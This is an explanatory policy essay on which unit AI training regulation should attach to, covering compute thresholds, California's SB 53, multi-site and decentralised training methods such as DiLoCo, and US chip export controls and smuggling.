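# Choosing the Regulated Unit When AI Training Is Spread Across Sites and Actors

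## What is a regulated unit, and why does spread-out training make it hard to choose one?

In AI regulation, a regulated unit is the thing a rule attaches to and officials count when they apply the rule. Laws and proposals on AI development use six main candidates: the chip, the cluster, the datacenter, the training run, the company and the model lineage. When one company trained one model in one building, the choice mattered less because a rule aimed at any of the six usually led to the same firm. Developers now run single training jobs across several sites, rent some of the hardware and start from other companies' models, so the six units lead to different places and people.

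Suppose Company A wants a model that writes software. It starts with Company B's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and trains it further at four sites, two of its own and two rented from a cloud provider. A law could treat each site as a separate unit or the whole project as one. It could count only Company A's computing or add the computing Company B used earlier. It could also put duties on the cloud provider or leave it out.

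A real model, Composer 2, comes close to this. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The main training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Another firm, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that produced practice attempts, on clusters in the United States and Europe. Fireworks AI, the supplier, says it used three or four clusters instead of one very large one. Moonshot said publicly that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform under a commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). At least three companies therefore contributed to one model.

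### The six units

An AI chip is a processor that can do many arithmetic operations at once. A FLOP is one such operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the number of operations performed to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. People use "compute" loosely for both, and for the hardware itself. A cluster is a set of AI chips linked so they can work on one job, and a datacenter is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters.

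A training run is the process that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It usually has stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large dataset, typically predicting the next piece of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

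Composer 2 went through all of these stages. Moonshot did the original pretraining. Cursor then continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short fine-tuning phase and finished with reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. After each reinforcement learning step, Cursor uploaded only the parameter changes to shared cloud storage, and the distant clusters used them to rebuild the current model without any direct connection to the training cluster. Chips can thus contribute to one training process without belonging to one tightly wired machine, which already makes it less clear what counts as "a cluster".

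A company is a legal person that can own things, sign contracts and pay fines. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. A model lineage is a model, the models it derives from, and the models derived from it. The table shows what each unit covers for Company A, assuming each site has 10,000 chips.

| Unit | What an official would count |
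|---|---|
| Chip | 40,000 chips, half of them rented |
| Cluster | Four, or one if the links between sites are enough to join them |
| Datacenter | Four, under two different operators |
| Training run | Company A's run alone, or that run plus Company B's |
| Company | Company A, and perhaps its affiliates, Company B or the cloud provider |
| Model lineage | Company B's model, Company A's, and whatever others build on either |

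### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. One standard estimate starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more when the program works out the correction. The other estimate starts from the hardware:

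training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip that peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. At full utilisation, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in several American laws, in the same time would take about 530,000 of these chips at full utilisation.

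Both formulas apply to Company A. Suppose Company B trained its 200-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company A then runs 10,000 chips at each of its four sites for 60 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, so each site performs about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the four together perform 8.3 × 10²⁵. Adding Company B's share brings the total to 1.07 × 10²⁶, so the same model is under 10²⁶ FLOP if only Company A's training is counted and over it if Company B's is included.

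The formulas also require information from different parties. Parameter and token counts come from the developer, and outsiders may have neither for a closed model. Chip counts and running times are available to both the developer and a datacenter operator, but the cloud provider in this example has them for only two of the four sites.

Both estimates require judgement. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, so putting the total into the first formula would overstate its compute more than thirtyfold. That formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts. Lawyers and engineers still dispute which of those operations should count.

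### Trigger, duty-holder, object and evidence

Regulating AI training involves four separate choices, which phrases like "regulating training runs" or "regulating companies" tend to merge. The trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must then comply. The object of the duty is what the duty-holder must test, secure or report on. The evidence is what a regulator can check. A law can use a different unit for each of these, as California's does.

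The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. SB 53 has two triggers, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The first is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The second, which brings heavier duties, is combined gross revenue of more than $500 million for the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

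The duties fall on the developer, defined as the person who trained or began to train the model, rather than on the whole group. An affiliate's revenue can put the developer over the threshold without giving the affiliate any duties.

The objects vary from duty to duty:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its frontier models in general, including how it protects unreleased model weights (the parameters) from theft.
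- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model at or before release.
- Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
- Critical safety incidents go to the same office within 15 days. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

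For evidence, officials rely mainly on what the developer publishes and files, supplemented by reports from protected employees. The transparency report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include the training compute, which determines whether the law applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the regimes it covered, including the EU's AI Act and the Biden administration's executive order, relied on compute figures from the companies themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to establish that a company had disclosed every relevant run.

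Bills with the same kind of trigger can place duties on different actors. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a training cost of at least $100 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that it would have placed obligations on operators of computing clusters and on auditors as well as developers. SB 1047 would have covered cloud providers such as Company A's, which SB 53 does not regulate.

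### Six tests for a unit

No unit is good for every purpose, but the same six questions apply to each.

- Does it track the risk? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommends as a default that a threshold should match the aim of the rule. If the aim is to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue may do. If it is to prevent misuse of a particular capability, test results for that capability fit better.
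- Can outsiders observe it? Chips and buildings are physical objects. A training run is an activity inside them, and most of its records sit with the developer.
- Is it known early enough? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results arrive only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only after release, so neither can readily trigger a duty to secure the training itself.
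- Is there someone to hold to account? Nobody can fine a chip. Each unit needs a route to a person with the power to change what happens, and for a rented site that may or may not be the owner.
- How easily can people split it? Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation, recalled a lesson from finance: American institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers break large sums into smaller ones. The name for this is structuring. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions observers who fear something similar under SB 53, with companies staying just below 10²⁶ operations or arranging their business around the $500 million line.
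- How many harmless actors does it catch? Much depends on where the line goes. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, that put three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold tenfold would have covered about six times as many of the models in that tally, dangerous or not.

California law includes part of this list. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. AGORA's copy of the law does not list ease of splitting as a factor.

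The tests also conflict with one another. Evaluations of what a finished model can do are a better guide to danger than an operation count, but they come late and cost more, so a regulator who wants early warning has to accept a cruder measure.

### Why training compute became the usual trigger

That trade-off is central to the original case for compute thresholds. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler argued for using training compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and hence its risks. It is also easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and compute providers can verify it without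 seeing trade secrets. They argued that such thresholds are hard to evade because using less compute produces a weaker model, and that they exclude small actors because compute rises with cost. They estimated that the hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million.

The training compute threshold was proposed only as an "initial filter". Compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should mostly determine which safeguards a developer needs. Many legislators adopted the filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it surveyed still attaches obligations to training compute and none to inference, the computing used to run a finished model.

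Part of the 2024 argument has weakened. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have since grown in relative importance. Composer 2 may be an extreme example. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reported that Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the model's training compute came from Moonshot's Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. This is the company's own figure, reported second-hand, but if it is roughly right, Cursor's additional training took about three times as much compute as the base model, and counting only Moonshot's run would have missed most of the training compute.

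The claim that compute is hard to evade also needs narrowing, because it holds only for a developer who trains with less compute. Company A gives up no capability if officials count its four sites separately or leave out Company B's run, since it uses the same compute and merely reports smaller numbers. Toner and Fist warned of this incentive when frontier training still took place in centralised, tightly connected clusters run by a small number of companies. They wrote that strict requirements tied to compute would encourage creative accounting, and that heavy rules on large clusters could push developers towards more decentralised chips, which regulators would find much harder to reach.

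## How far can training be spread across sites and owners today?

Large AI companies already train frontier models across several datacenters. Groups that pool machines from many owners over the internet train at a much smaller scale. Their biggest run as of March 2026, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

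Distributed and decentralised training use similar methods, and policy writing often confuses them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish them by whether the chips are in one location or many, and whether one party or many contribute them.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised, such as xAI's Grok 3 | "Distributed", such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
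| Many parties | No known example | Decentralised, such as INTELLECT-1 |

They use "distributed" training to mean multi-site training, in which one coordinator runs a single job across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and no central entity coordinates them. Other writers, including Epoch AI, use "decentralised" for both.

The coordinator of a multi-site run does not have to own the sites, as Cursor's use of Fireworks AI's clusters showed. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two datacenters 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. Another company, QTS, owns the buildings, and a third, Zayo, supplies the fibre. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no decentralised training network had yet fully eliminated central control. Most kept a server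 that merged everyone's updates or an organisation that assigned the work.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train large models with data parallelism, which means running several copies of the model at once on different data. Each step has three parts:

1. Each copy processes its share of a batch of text and works out how every parameter should change to reduce its errors. This list of corrections is the gradient.
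2. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every copy applies the same average, so all of them are identical again before the next batch.

The exchange is the hard part over long distances. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself, and it has to cross the network at every step. A rough estimate of the time is:

exchange time ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed

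The factor of 2 covers sending the gradient and receiving the average back. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this calculation to a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per number and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

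More bandwidth shortens the exchange of data between sites but does not remove the delay that comes with distance. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that data in fibre travels at only two-thirds of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal takes more than 70 milliseconds to cover 9,000 miles one way, while chips in ordinary training update one another several times a second. Each copy of the model also has to wait for the slowest copy, so a single failed chip can hold up the whole run.

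### Training alone and averaging later

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the exchanges much rarer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Each round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
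4. The system averages these changes across the sites, updates the shared model and gives every site the new version.

With M sites, the average change is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here θ_start are the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ_m are site m's parameters at the end. Subtracting Δ from θ_start would average the sites' copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser with momentum, which carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, the original experiments produced much better models this way than with plain averaging.

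Suppose Company A, from the earlier example, trains a 200-billion-parameter model across its four sites over links of 5 gigabits per second, with 16 bits per number. One exchange takes about 21 minutes. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the sites would spend less than 1% of their time computing in ordinary training, which exchanges after every step. Exchanging once every 100 steps would raise that to about 44%.

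Training copies separately between exchanges produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute, because the copies drift apart. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. More sites make the problem worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training when there are few copies, but that at equal compute its results decline as the number of copies or the number of steps between exchanges increases.

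Epoch AI estimates that training a model across eight sites instead of one hurts its performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the number of sites in the experiments.

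### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but it still sends the whole model at once when each round ends. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, which lowers the peak load on the link. Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. The method also cuts each number sent to 4 bits. For Company A, that would shorten the exchange to just over five minutes. Each round contains nearly 17 minutes of computing, so in principle all of the sending could happen while the sites compute.

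In return, sites work with slightly outdated parameters and less precise numbers. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that short delays make little difference to quality. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, tested the effect of rounding by simulating training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A tiny model trained to completion did well with 5 bits per number, while 4 bits raised its final error by 1.8%. Over a longer run, this increase in error disappeared once the central hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated a single bit per number early in training, but Reddy had no measurements for the later stages, when the tiny model had needed more precision.

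Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep pace with one another. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser merges the fragments once it has received them from a minimum number of learners, possibly just one, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down can rejoin later.

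Decoupled DiLoCo mainly improves reliability. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken machines and continue, and 27% for one that couldn't. In real training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training on text and image tests.

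Not waiting for slower machines can hurt the model, though. In one experiment with two types of chip, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the synchroniser could proceed with a single learner. Adding a short grace period, in which the synchroniser collected late updates if it had time to spare, raised the score to 37.0.

### Runs with one coordinator

Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as frontier models trained in more than one datacenter. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how far apart the datacenters were.

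*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its frontier model Muse Wonder on the first phase of Prometheus, a supercluster in New Albany, Ohio. During pretraining, the system spent more than 85% of its time on useful work. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of AI chips in several linked buildings, which Meta's engineers describe as "functioning as a single machine", and Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) says the Prometheus network spans more than 100 kilometres and depends on extremely fast, dedicated connections.

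Low-communication methods have covered much longer distances with smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly the speed that existing connections between datacenters can provide. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a separate simulation of eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google's models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with conventional training.

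Core Automation, an AI company, has trained a larger model across a greater distance. Lorica reports that the model had roughly 32 billion parameters and was trained on clusters in the United States and Asia, 9,000 miles apart, over a 25-gigabit connection. The company says the model did slightly better than its baseline. This is a much stronger demonstration than Google's that distant sites can train a model together, although 32 billion parameters is still small next to Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion.

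An academic experiment went less well. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Its perplexity was 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained at one site. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Training across two sites gave a perplexity of 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, compared with less than six at one site.

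Some of that delay came from a mismatch between the machines. In one test, the faster site was idle for 75% of each round until the researchers gave it more work. They also kept the number of steps and the amount of data per step equal, which ruled out some adjustments that can help low-communication training. Palanciyan and colleagues call the method "operational rather than competitive," meaning it is useful to researchers who have time on several supercomputers but not enough on any one of them.

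### The case for linking large datacenters

Even companies that can afford a single giant site have a reason to spread training across several, because it can give them access to more electricity. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that a network of sites across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts for the single campuses then under discussion.

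Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt datacenters before they train this way. Transformer draws a similar conclusion from what companies spend, arguing that they would not go to such trouble to build giant datacenters if splitting up the work cost them little. The same companies are also paying to connect their datacenters. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion for this purpose.

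By November 2026, networks that join AI clusters in different regions had become a market of their own. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on such networks.

Smaller sites do not automatically solve the power problem. Lorica considers replacing a one-gigawatt campus with forty sites of 25 megawatts each. In one simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites with a combined demand of 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. Grid rules can also count separate sites together. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule combines related facilities within a mile of each other once their total demand reaches 50 megawatts.

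### Runs on many owners' machines

Decentralised training has to work with slower links than these, and with participants who come and go. Lidin and colleagues compared three models trained over the internet with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

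| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Prime Intellect, a start-up, coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. The run peaked at 14 machines with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 chips. Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, and then the machines spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Compute alone evidently does not guarantee a good model in this setting. Consilience, from another start-up, Nous Research, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU.

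Covenant-72B shows a large improvement. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with a little over half the training data, but scored lower on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (80.6% against 84.3%). Differences in the data could explain some of both the win and the losses. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the current frontier.

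Much of the improvement came from compression. Participants trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in the update, at 2 bits each, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. This cut the data sent more than 146-fold. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 82%, with a model one-seventh the size.

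Covenant-72B was also open to anyone with suitable hardware, whereas the organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience approved participants in advance. A program called a validator scored updates by testing whether they improved the model's predictions on a sample of text. It compared the improvement on the data it had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data, which helped to catch people who copied others' work. The best updates, up to 20 per round, went into the model, and contributors earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor.

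At least 70 participants contributed during the run, but on average only 16.9 did so in any one round. The organisers expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, a high-end datacenter chip. At that minimum, about 135 chips were working at a time. The organisers also chose the model's design and data, and lowered a learning rate late in the run when progress stalled, so the project still had someone in charge even though participation was open.

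In DiLoCo and related methods, each participant has to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers once the model gets large. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This arrangement suits larger models better than small ones, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the computing. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter one through a network of volunteers.

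Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of the machines only generate attempts at tasks, and they can do so with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralisation. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

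### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. Compute for decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and for frontier training about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B, which was still training when Epoch AI published this estimate, improved what decentralised training could produce. Its compute falls within Epoch AI's range for the largest earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it did not change the scale by much.

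Epoch AI doubts that internet speeds will be the main obstacle. It calculates that stronger compression of updates would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger. Developers normally increase training data in proportion to model size, so an eightfold larger model takes about 64 times the compute. Sending updates in the background could double the size again and quadruple the compute. With both changes, the training run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. No one has yet combined these techniques at that scale.

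Finding enough chips looks harder. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, the one behind Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a frontier datacenter. Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge how much such networks might grow:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. That rate would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different workload, so the figure indicates only a rough scale.
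- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded from these that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, though the top of that range depends on an incentive as strong as Bitcoin's. Overall, it judged that these networks would probably not catch up with the frontier this decade, partly because the leading companies can build more efficient datacenters and have little reason to train over the public internet. Those companies can also adopt whatever the decentralised projects invent.

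### The number of chips

None of these methods substantially reduces the computing that training requires. Google tested adding spare chips to a run for part of its duration while holding the total number of operations fixed, and at the most generous setting the run took 38% less time. Kryś and colleagues say that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies owned datacenters that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across multiple locations.

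In the earlier example, Company A used 40,000 chips for 60 days. It could put them in one building or divide them among eight sites and still need 40,000. If the penalty that Epoch AI calculated for eight sites applied in full, an equally good model would take 60,000 chips for 60 days, or 40,000 for 90 days.

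## What can a rule attached to the chip achieve?

Company A needs its 40,000 chips however it arranges its training, so the chip is the smallest stable unit a law can use. Every chip also has to be made, shipped and installed, so officials have several chances to count it.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest layers. A government can therefore regulate a handful of firms instead of thousands of users, much as some emissions laws apply to fuel suppliers instead of drivers.

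The most developed chip rules are American export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. They exist to keep advanced computing away from China and other rivals, not to make AI development safer, but they show what a rule attached to the chip can and can't do.

### Defining a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance":

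total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. BIS's first rule, from October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100 met both criteria.

The rule covered only chips that met both the processing performance and link speed thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link speed alone. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800, then did the same with the newer H100, which became the H800. Neither chip lost any processing performance, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

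BIS rewrote the definition a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test and added "performance density", which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its density was at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The density test guards against a form of structuring in which a maker sells several small chips, each below the performance threshold, that together match a large one.

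Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below both lines of the lower band.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
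| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The second redesign reduced the chip's usefulness for training much more than the first. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a buyer would need nearly seven times as many to do the same training in the same time. But the H20 kept fast links and fast memory, which make it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but it reversed that decision in the summer.

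BIS has since loosened the policy for some stronger chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia's H200 is eligible, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has stopped selling it under these licences.

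A chip's performance is also hard to judge from the outside, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has placed obligations on factories. Under a rule it amended in April (BIS, 2026), officials presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls. A manufacturer or packaging company can overcome this presumption, for example, by showing that an approved firm designed or packaged the chip.

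### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control how much computing power each country could import. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

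The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost no advanced AI chips. Each remaining country had a quota of 790 million points of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Approved companies could build outside these quotas but had limits of their own. Those based in the United States or an allied country could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country there.

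Because the quotas counted points instead of chips, buyers gained nothing by ordering a larger number of weaker chips or by dividing chips among several sites in one country. The weakness was an exemption for small orders, which let each buyer import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against the national quota. Ten nominally separate buyers could have imported the equivalent of 17,000 this way unless officials recognised them as one.

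The quotas never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it.

### Smuggling and chip registries

An export licence controls a sale, but the buyer can move the chip afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged smuggling to China before. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

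Nvidia chief Jensen Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to datacenters and cloud providers. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Huang said Nvidia grew suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, when it refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia later stopped shipments to the company. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, but it denies wrongdoing. In a separate case from March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

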